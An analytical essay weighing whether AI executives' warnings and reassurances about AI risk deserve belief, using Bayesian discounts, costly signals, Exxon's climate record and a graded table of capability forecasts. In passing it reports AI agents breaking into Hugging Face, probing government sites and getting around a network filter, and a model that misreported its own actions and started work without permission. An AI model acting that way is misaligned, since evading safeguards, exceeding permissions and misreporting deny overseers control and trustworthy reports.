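The best defence of leaders who warn about AI risk is that keeping quiet would make them worse people. Someone who runs a laboratory, sees its models deceive their testers and thinks later models could escape control ought to tell the public, even if the warning also brings the company attention. Tobacco companies are still despised for publicly doubting a danger their own scientists had recognised. It would be odd to expect executives to be candid and then treat their warnings as proof of marketing. Amodei notes that Anthropic's warnings have led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture regulators.

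This defence justifies the act of warning but doesn't make the warning accurate. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and some farmers were sincere enough to leave their crops in the fields, but they were wrong.

A small calculation shows how much sincerity can contribute. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain danger is real, and then becomes completely sure that a leader believes in it. How far the 20% should move depends on how well the leader's beliefs follow the facts:

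P(real, given belief) = P(belief, if real) × 0.2 / [P(belief, if real) × 0.2 + P(belief, if not real) × 0.8].

Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of being real before we take a leader's belief in it into account. If the leader would believe in the danger 60% of the time when it is real and 50% of the time when it is not, the belief raises that chance to 0.12/0.52, or about 23%. If the figures are 90% and 10%, the chance rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. The leader is sincere in both cases but is better at telling real dangers from false ones in the second. The way to measure that ability is to check the leader's earlier forecasts.

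Sincerity also doesn't settle who should be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern is genuine. He still objects to letting the industry regulate itself, because Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is winning.

### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it

Leaders' continued work on AI raises doubts about whether they believe their own warnings. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the May 2023 extinction statement, argued that leaders who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out should shut down their data centres at once. It also warned against "Prometheans" who profit from bringing people fire and want the public to trust them as firefighters.

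In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) develops the moral objection at greater length. He asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives as a drawbridge starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström then compares the driver with Altman, who at the time was deciding whether to release GPT-5. He admits that the cases differ, since nobody knows the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe, and the possible benefits and losses are far larger than in the taxi. Unlike the driver, though, Altman did not ask the people he might be putting at risk.

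Häggström does not demand zero risk, since even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in disaster. He draws on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release.

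A one-in-a-million risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström thinks this should count heavily in the decision, but he doesn't treat it as conclusive, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. He relies more on the burden of proof. He estimates that the current risk is well into double-digit percentages, but even people who doubt that figure can accept that developers should have to show the risk is small before they release a model. Leaders who offer reassurance should also have to support their claims, so Huang needs to give evidence for his "0 per cent" if he wants others to rely on it.

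Consent is harder to define for a technology than in medicine, where each patient can refuse. If each person on Earth could veto a technology, no large project would go ahead. Without a veto, some people will bear a risk they rejected. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. No country has held such an election. Amodei supports part of this position, writing that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology and that a slower pace would allow time for public deliberation.

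The standard reply is that a careful company which abstains leaves the field to careless ones. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company stays out, and its better safeguards would reduce that to 15% if it takes part. But if its competition also makes everyone hurry, the risk could rise to 25% instead. Amodei's Race to the Top works best when Anthropic leads, and he accepts that a company in the lead also speeds up the field.

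The companies' history gives some reason for doubt. Häggström, following an earlier survey, describes how distrust of DeepMind helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and how distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Each new founder could claim to be a safer developer of AI, and the result was more competitors.

Häggström answers that "someone else will" explains the behaviour without excusing it. He compares it to always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off when they both do. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that one company could make the world safer by leaving, because when one player holds back, the other can benefit by defecting. The solution is an agreement that binds everyone. Häggström wants one, starting with regulation in the United States.

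A leader who builds AI only because others would otherwise do worse should welcome such an agreement. Amodei's November outline of possible legislation, which would require audits and limit the pace of progress, is consistent with that. OpenAI's record is more mixed. It called for mandatory national rules in September, but Axios reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

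### Testing sincerity by what it costs

Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that learners protect themselves against liars by watching what speakers do. A credibility-enhancing display is an act that fits a person's stated belief and that the person would be unlikely to perform without holding it. Henrich's example is someone who says a mushroom is safe and then eats it. Economists use the related term "costly signal" for an act that would be too great a sacrifice for someone who did not mean it.

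The mushroom is an unusually good case because eating it also tests the claim. Onlookers can see whether the eater falls ill. When a researcher resigns out of fear of AI, onlookers learn about the researcher's state of mind but nothing new about AI. So when AI leaders act on a belief, the useful questions are how much they gave up by acting and whether someone without the belief would have done the same.

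In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The promise was easy to keep at the time, because its models were far from dangerous enough to trigger a pause. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, when keeping it could be expensive. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The withdrawal is evidence that Anthropic is less willing to make sacrifices for caution than it once said. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's leaders don't believe in the danger, because anyone who sincerely accepts the duty to build will think it pointless to stop while others carry on.

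In the November essay, Amodei makes a new promise of the same kind, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Nobody outside the company can tell when that condition has been met, so for now Anthropic gives up nothing by making the promise.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also said it was ready to slow down again if it could not guarantee enough control, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian report on the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, whose models had breached three outside organisations during tests, announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

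These pauses used up time in a close race. But an executive who dismissed the risk of human extinction could have ordered the same two-week pause. Any company whose software had just attacked outsiders would have strong reasons to stop and repair its defences, including lawsuits and angry customers.

OpenAI's pause in September was broader. After an agent in training got around a network filter, the company suspended other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, and said it would resume training only once it was confident of additional safeguards. A pause with no end date is a stronger signal than a two-week pause, because the company commits to it without knowing how much it will lose. But the pause also came just as OpenAI was disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, which would have made carrying on as before damaging to the company.

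In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, the model wrote better than its predecessor and handled long tasks with less help. It also misreported its own actions more often, started work without permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

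OpenAI gave up some revenue and a chance to extend its lead, but kept most of its investment. InfoCity reports that OpenAI plans to use the same base model for further training and for new models in the GPT-6 series, and that the September pause did not apply to GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra, released a few weeks earlier, remained available.

Ordinary commercial caution could also explain the decision. An assistant that lies about whether it has finished a job is a poor product, and Zuckerberg has argued that customers will refuse agents that disobey them. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, described the aim partly in those terms. In remarks quoted by Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026), Jain spoke of finding a balance between keeping a model within the scope of its task and making sure it isn't negligent in its work, even when it meets obstacles. The cancellation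 is good evidence that OpenAI enforces some standard before release, but weak evidence of whether Altman expects a catastrophe.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the company closely, wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choices in ways that are not obvious.

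The embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September may be a better signal of sincerity than any of the pauses. These are outsiders with access like an employee's, who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Accepting them is riskier for a company that is pretending than for one that means what it says, because they could expose the pretence. Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would adopt the same arrangement, and Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic's evaluators had begun work. How much this proves will depend on whether the company can dismiss the evaluators and whether they can publish findings it dislikes.

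### People who gave up their jobs

Individuals have sometimes given up more, relative to what they had, than the companies have. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After an outcry, OpenAI said it would not take the equity back. His refusal is still strong evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose the money at the time. Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity had vested, according to NDTV.

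Other resignations are harder to interpret. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's departure with several earlier ones. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk, but he was 75 and had also mentioned his age. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever then founded his own AI company, and Leike joined Anthropic. Because both stayed in AI, their departures are better evidence that they distrusted OpenAI's management than that they thought nobody should build the technology.

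Audience size doesn't help rank these warnings by credibility. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's drew 6.1 million and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew roughly 1 million. Lichtenberg points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated. A cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one. Lichtenberg also notes that the public had turned against data centres by September, which gave Coxon a more receptive audience.

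People who stay may believe the same things as people who leave. Hubinger supported Coxon's warning and kept his job at Anthropic, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning would have been, but some of them presumably stayed for the reason Amodei gives, that they can do more good inside. An outsider therefore can't tell from the number of resignations how many employees are afraid.

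An employee's resignation also doesn't make a chief executive more credible. Coxon left because he thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". His sacrifice is evidence that he was sincere in his own warning, which was partly about Amodei and Altman.

Leaders who play down the danger have done even less to show that they are sincere. Huang sells more processors when companies build faster, and Zuckerberg can go on developing Meta's models, so both have reason to reassure the public even if they privately have doubts. A reassuring leader could show sincerity by accepting unlimited legal liability for damage done by the company's AI systems. Leaders would expect this to cost them little only if they really believed that serious harm won't happen.

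## Do leaders gain more from warning of danger or from playing it down?

People who dismiss Huang's reassurances as sales talk often say the same about Amodei's and Altman's warnings. Both suspicions could be right, since a chip maker and an AI laboratory sell different things to different customers. How far to discount a statement depends on how likely the leader was to make it regardless of the facts.

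### Why a warning might pay

A company that calls its product a threat to civilisation is also claiming that the product is extremely powerful. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that such a warning is a form of marketing because it "implicitly certifies" the technology's power and therefore its market value. They note that the executives who warn of catastrophe also ask for huge investments, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build faster than China. They think fear and hype support each other, because the danger justifies spending on safer systems and the promised benefits give the builders the authority to carry on.

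*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists further gains from warning of danger. Recruits like work that sounds important. Strict rules on dangerous AI can burden small rivals more than large companies, which can afford the lawyers and the testing. A leader can also call for rules on future superintelligence while avoiding rules on products already on sale, and a debate about extinction leaves less time to discuss copyright, surveillance and low pay. News outlets profit too, because frightening stories attract readers.

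Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts AI executives with the American cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse and point to future dangers when governments are about to act on present ones. In March 2023, when Musk and others called for a pause in AI development, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. None of the executives who signed the call went on to pause. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the words of the May extinction statement and praising voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

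This sequence would fit a deliberate strategy, but Kayser-Bril offers no document or witness as evidence of one. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month as the pause letter, and the model could have alarmed both executives and politicians. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign that letter, which asked for a pause that would have hurt OpenAI most. The talk of future risk also didn't prevent regulation. The AI Act the EU adopted in 2024 placed extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had not singled out.

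### Did talk of extinction have these effects?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assessed the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They broke the claim into four alleged effects: more hype and investment, more influence for executives over policy, more corporate talk about the future, and more laws aimed at future systems. For each, they asked whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

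Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings caused the rise. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and could also account for why more people began to worry. AI executives have a prominent voice in policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who usually minimised risks. Companies also have to deal with present harms that damage their brands. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. California also acted on current problems that year, when its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on issues such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

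The paper is more convincing about distraction than about profit. Politicians can give more attention to deepfakes in the same year that a warning helps a company raise money. ChatGPT may account for most of the investment boom, but warnings could still have added to it. Pichai's response is a single case, and Google had little choice once the images had embarrassed it. Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 pause letter, so he has a conflict of interest too. Even so, critics who say that warnings raise money have yet to show it. They could start by comparing the valuations of companies whose leaders warn of danger with those of companies whose leaders play it down.

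### The executives who dismiss the danger

A rough comparison suggests that a company can gain value without its leader warning of danger. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Both facts appear in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a December 2024 survey of executives' statements by the journalist Garrison Lovely.

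Lovely reasoned that if fear of extinction served the largest technology companies, their leaders would be spreading it. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, but Musk was the only current leader of a big one who said outright that AI threatened human existence. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether such fears were valid or hysterical, and chose "more hysterical". Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but didn't answer a question about extinction. Nadella said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, though Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had just signed the extinction statement. Nadella has since become more cautious, but Huang and Zuckerberg were still reassuring the public in 2026.

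The survey is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon and Apple had enormous sales before ChatGPT came out, so they would have gained little by making AI sound dangerous. A young company that needs billions from investors has more reason to make its product sound powerful.

In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he joked that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. He had no AI product to advertise, but he was about to ask donors and researchers to join a laboratory devoted to safe AI, and warning of danger would have helped him persuade them. A reader commenting on a copy of the article from The Obsolete Newsletter suggested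 that Altman had exaggerated the danger to win support and dropped the subject once safety became less profitable. Lovely, who wrote the article, largely accepted that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015.

The idea that AI could be dangerous didn't begin as marketing. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for their book on AI and extinction, *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall that they and other researchers were warning about smarter-than-human AI years before these companies existed. They say they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish, and advised Amodei against his push to build ever larger models. They also mention Lina Khan, who put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 15% in 2023, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission.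 People with no AI product to sell therefore came to the same fear on their own, though this doesn't show that the danger is real.

### How interests vary by company, audience and date

If AI development slowed, Nvidia would lose orders from every laboratory at once. Anthropic would lose time too, but it sells itself as the careful choice, so concern about safety can bring it customers and staff. One company can even gain from opposite arguments, as Microsoft did when two companies close to it lobbied on open-source AI. *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper cited by a reader of Obsolete, discusses this lobbying. GitHub, which Microsoft owns and which hosts shared code, argued that the law should leave open-source AI alone. OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested, argued that models above a certain level of power should not be open.

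California's Senate Bill 1047, a catastrophic-risk bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, tested whether companies that spoke of extinction wanted binding rules. It covered only the largest models, so it would have affected mainly the leading companies, not their small rivals. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI's opposition is hard to reconcile with the theory that its warnings were meant to bring about regulation. It fits better with the suspicion that a company may want to be known for requesting rules more than it wants to be bound by them.

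Leaders' incentives also depend on their audience. If Anyone Builds It contrasts Altman's 2015 blog post with his testimony to Congress in May 2023, in which he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as possible concerns, but not extinction. A chief executive has an obvious reason to leave out the worst case when speaking to people who can pass laws. But two weeks later Altman signed the extinction statement, which the same legislators could read in the newspapers, so he can't have been trying hard to hide his view from them.

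Companies also have a legal incentive to warn of danger in documents for investors. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a headline according to which Anthropic warned in a filing that AI may pose "Existential risks to humanity". When American companies offer shares to the public, their filings normally list everything that could go seriously wrong, partly because shareholders may sue over a risk that was left out. Such a warning is more a legal precaution than marketing, so readers should treat it differently from a speech.

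Leaders' statements also change over time. In November 2023 Altman said, "I actually don’t think we’re all going to go extinct", and in 2024 he left extinction out of *The Intelligence Age*. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* that October partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely thinks both men felt new pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as their companies grew, but allows that they may simply have changed their minds. In September 2026, when their companies were far larger, both called for a slower pace after the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that growth alone had not softened their earlier statements. Either the evidence had changed their minds or their interests had changed again, perhaps because the attack had made reassurance harder to believe.

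Warnings may also reduce public support for AI companies, but the evidence for this is mixed. Luccioni and LaCroix report that places including San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted the construction of data centres, the buildings full of processors on which AI runs. They attribute the opposition largely to strain on electricity, water and land, which would have angered residents even if executives had never mentioned extinction. Their argument also implies that executives' warnings could both promote companies and hurt them, since the warnings might feed a panic about AI that helps to block data centres.

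### Working out a discount

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a leader's interests should matter. This calculation uses what a leader says, rather than what they believe as in the calculation about sincerity, because interests can make a leader's statements differ from their beliefs.

Suppose a listener starts with a 10% probability that some risk is severe. A leader would warn with probability 0.8 if it is severe and 0.6 if it is not, because alarm is good for business. After a warning,

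P(severe, given the warning) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.62 ≈ 13%.

If the leader would raise a false alarm with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6, the result for the same warning is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%.

The same calculation works for reassurance. If a leader always either warns or reassures, the probabilities of the two add up to 1. The first leader therefore reassures with probability 0.2 if the risk is severe and 0.4 if it is not, so hearing reassurance lowers the probability of severe risk from 10% to 0.02 / 0.38, or about 5%. The table also includes two more invented leaders, one who gains from public calm and one whose statements are unrelated to the facts.

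| Invented leader | Chance of warning if the risk is severe | Chance of warning if it is not | Probability after a warning | Probability after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from alarm | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% | 5% |
| Mostly follows the evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% | 3% |
| Gains from calm | 0.2 | 0.05 | 31% | 9% |
| Says whatever pays | 0.7 | 0.7 | 10% | 10% |

A leader who gains from playing down danger seldom warns of it, but when one does, the warning deserves as much weight as one from a leader who mostly follows the evidence. Wang's doubt about keeping control of self-improving AI may be such a warning, since his employer, Zuckerberg, has rejected a slowdown. Huang's "0 per cent" is the usual message from someone in his position, and on these numbers it would lower the estimated risk only from 10% to 9%.

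Even if a leader says whatever is profitable, their warning is no reason to think the danger is smaller. Someone who put the risk at 10% before the warning should still put it at 10% afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise write that whether a warning is profitable has no effect on whether the danger is real. A critic who concludes from Altman's warnings that AI is safe is making a mistake, unless Altman is more likely to warn when AI is safe.

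Agreement among leaders is weaker evidence when they share the same interests. If ten leaders who gain from alarm all warned, and each had judged the evidence independently, the probability would rise from 10% to about 66%. If they all warned because the same investors like to hear it, ten warnings would be worth little more than one. The number of signatures on a statement is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, especially when many signatories work for the same few companies.

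Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real leader, because nobody can observe what Altman would have said in a world where AI was safe. A listener can still adjust the false-alarm figure. It should be lower if a leader's tone changes after new test results or if the leader does something costly, such as giving up equity, and higher if the tone changes with the audience or the need for money.

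### What Exxon's scientists knew

The best-documented case of industry leaders contradicting their own experts is that of the oil company Exxon. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists for projections of future temperatures. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five papers written between 1977 and 2003, and compared them with the warming that followed.

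A projection passed the test if its trend matched the observed trend within the statistical uncertainty. Between 63% and 83% passed, depending on the measure and on whether several scenarios in one graph counted separately. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, in line with models from universities and governments. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A score of 100% means perfect agreement with the observations, and 0% means the projection did no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's own models averaged 72%. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

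The company's chief executives nonetheless told the public that the science was uncertain. In 2000 Lee Raymond wrote that scientific understanding was not sufficient "to make reasonable predictions", although his own scientists had been making them for two decades. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, still spoke of uncertainty about the main causes of climate change. Two of the three authors disclose that they have contributed expert advice to lawsuits against oil companies. Their account of the company's motives should therefore be read with care, but anyone can repeat their comparison of the predictions with measured temperatures.

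Exxon shows that a company can understand a danger well while its leaders deny it. Because that is a case of false reassurance, it doesn't support the charge that AI leaders exaggerate, and it doesn't show that Meta or Nvidia is hiding a frightening forecast. Exxon's scientists applied well-understood physics to a quantity that other people measured every year. No AI laboratory has a tested model of how likely people are to lose control of AI, so a secret estimate of p(doom) might be no better than a public one. Internal results on what a model can do, or how often it deceives its testers, would be much closer to Exxon's projections, and regulators have good reason to ask for them.

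Five of the twelve Exxon documents were published papers, so anyone who read both the company's scientists and its chief executives could see part of the contradiction. Outsiders can likewise compare what an AI company's scientists publish with what its chief executive says.

Evidence about what AI leaders say in private is mostly second-hand. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. This is evidence that Zuckerberg had a commercial motive for playing down the danger, but not that he was secretly afraid. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called efforts to prevent AI from replacing humanity "speciesist". An anonymous employee of a leading AI company, who had discussed the founders' fear with many of the people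 involved, told Lovely that it was usually "quite a genuine concern".

Confidentiality agreements can hide better evidence about risk. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to risks. Swoboda and colleagues cite the complaint as a sign that OpenAI preferred to limit discussion of all kinds of harm rather than advertise them.

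### Overconfidence without a motive

Even a leader with no reason to mislead anyone may be a poor forecaster. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used ten years of quarterly surveys of American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers. Each executive predicted the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year and gave a range, with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would fall below it and a 1-in-10 chance that the return would exceed it. A well-calibrated executive's range should contain the true return 80% of the time.

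Across more than 13,300 forecasts, executives' ranges contained the actual market return 36.3% of the time, and only 59% of the time even in the calmest quarters. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual returns spanned 42.2 points. Executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies' projects. One possible reason, which Ben-David and colleagues mention, is that companies promote people who take large risks and happen to succeed. Founders of AI companies have been through an even harsher selection of this kind.

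These executives had little to gain by misleading the researchers, and about half of them did not give their names. Removing an AI leader's conflict of interest would therefore not be enough to make their forecasts well calibrated. Experience may not be enough either. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) found that finance chiefs widened their ranges considerably after a miss but remained overconfident. They learned the right answer within a year, whereas a leader who predicts catastrophe by 2040 will wait much longer to be corrected.

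The comparison has limits. Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives Duke University approached replied, and those who did may have been unusually sure of themselves. Share prices are also very hard to predict, whereas the head of a laboratory has some control over what it builds next. The ratio of 42.2 to 14.5 therefore doesn't justify making every AI leader's range of dates three times as wide.

Boutros and colleagues also found that the finance chiefs' central forecasts were not systematically too high or too low. Their study is therefore a reason to treat AI leaders' forecasts as less certain than they sound, but it doesn't show whether the leaders overstate or understate the danger. The direction of the correction is clear only for the most extreme claims, since any correction would have to raise Huang's zero and lower Musk's "100%".

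## How accurate have leaders been about what AI can do?

Unlike the finance chiefs' forecasts, AI leaders' best-known capability forecasts have mostly missed in the same direction, because the leaders expected too much too soon. The forecasts in the table became famous partly because they were bold, so they aren't a fair sample of leaders' predictions.

Exact wording matters here because news reports often changed it. Amodei's words from March 2025 come from the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The statements by Musk and Eric Schmidt, and Zuckerberg's forecast about code at Meta, come from jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, no longer spoke for an AI company, but reporters often quote him alongside people who do.

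| Speaker and date | Claim | Stated confidence | Deadline | Outcome by late 2026 | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, January 2022 | A model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the objects on it | "Never" | None | Too pessimistic | A right answer may not show understanding |
| Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | "Probably" | End of 2025 | Missed | Smarter at what? |
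| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | "May" | End of 2025 | True of some programming teams, doubtful elsewhere | Gives no number of agents or companies |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Meta and others have an AI that works as a "midlevel engineer" | "Probably" | End of 2025 | Probably late | No test of a midlevel engineer |
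| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | "Will" | End of 2027 | Open | May or may not include physical work |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | "I think" | June to September 2025 | Late | Whose code, and what counts as code? |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes "essentially all of the code" | "May" | March 2026 | Not reached across Anthropic | "May" is hard to prove wrong |
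| Arvind Krishna, chief executive of IBM, March 2025 | AI could write 20–30% of code, not 90% | "I think" | None | Too low at Google and Anthropic | No date |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025 | AI writes "most of the code" for certain Meta projects | "I would guess" | April to October 2026 | Unsettled | Doesn't cover all of Meta's code |
| Musk, June 2025 | Superintelligence "smarter than any human at anything" | "May" for 2025, "for sure" for 2026 | End of 2026 | Musk claims it; others dispute it | Does "anything" include physical skills? |
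| Schmidt, July 2025 | AI-based "world-class mathematicians" | "Likely" | July 2026 | Arguable | No test of world class |

### Forecasts with no agreed test

Musk predicted superhuman AI for years before declaring in November 2026 that it had arrived. According to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, he said in 2020 that AI would be "vastly smarter" than people within five years. In 2024 he expected it to pass any single human in 2025, but by June 2025 he was certain only about 2026. jessicata graded the claim for 2025 "mostly false", and noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Musk's wording for 2026 is easier to check, because one task at which some person still beats every AI system would refute it. LeCun's examples of driving and robotics would refute it if Musk meant to include physical skills.

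Altman wrote in his essay *Reflections* that the "first" agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, a forecast so hedged that it could hardly fail. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the amount of code each of the company's engineers added began to climb that year, when Claude started running code instead of just suggesting it. If agents at a few software companies are enough to meet the forecast, Altman was right. But AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as missed, which makes sense only if he meant companies in general.

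Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that could work as a midlevel engineer in 2025. Anthropic says its own engineers start by carrying out tasks that someone else has specified, and with experience are given a goal and work out the method themselves. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% in November 2025. These figures are rough because another Claude model judged the results, but a midlevel engineer would need to succeed at far more than 26% of such tasks, so Zuckerberg seems to have been some months early.

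His April 2025 forecast is harder to settle. Meta's target for 2026 was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If every engineer wrote the same amount of code and the other 35% used no AI, just meeting that target would mean using AI for about 49% of the code (0.65 × 0.75). The target also measures code that engineers used AI for, which is a looser standard than code that AI wrote.

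Schmidt made his forecast in the same month that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Olympiad is a contest for school pupils, so a gold medal doesn't make anyone a world-class mathematician. But by January 2026, AI systems had produced proofs for a few of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People who think a mathematician's main job is proving new theorems could say that Schmidt was right, or nearly so, while those who think it is choosing which theorems are worth proving would want more evidence.

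### Ninety per cent of the code

On 10 March 2025 an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations asked Amodei about AI's effect on jobs. Using programming as his example, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, or by 10 September at the latest, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. In the same answer he said that programmers would still have to specify what an app should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

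Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported the claim that week as 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption dropped his "may" from the twelve-month forecast. His answer was about employment, so "all code" is the natural reading, but he introduced the claim with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience.

After the deadline passed, Amodei defended the forecast by applying it to fewer companies. In September he said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff of Salesforce that the 90% forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

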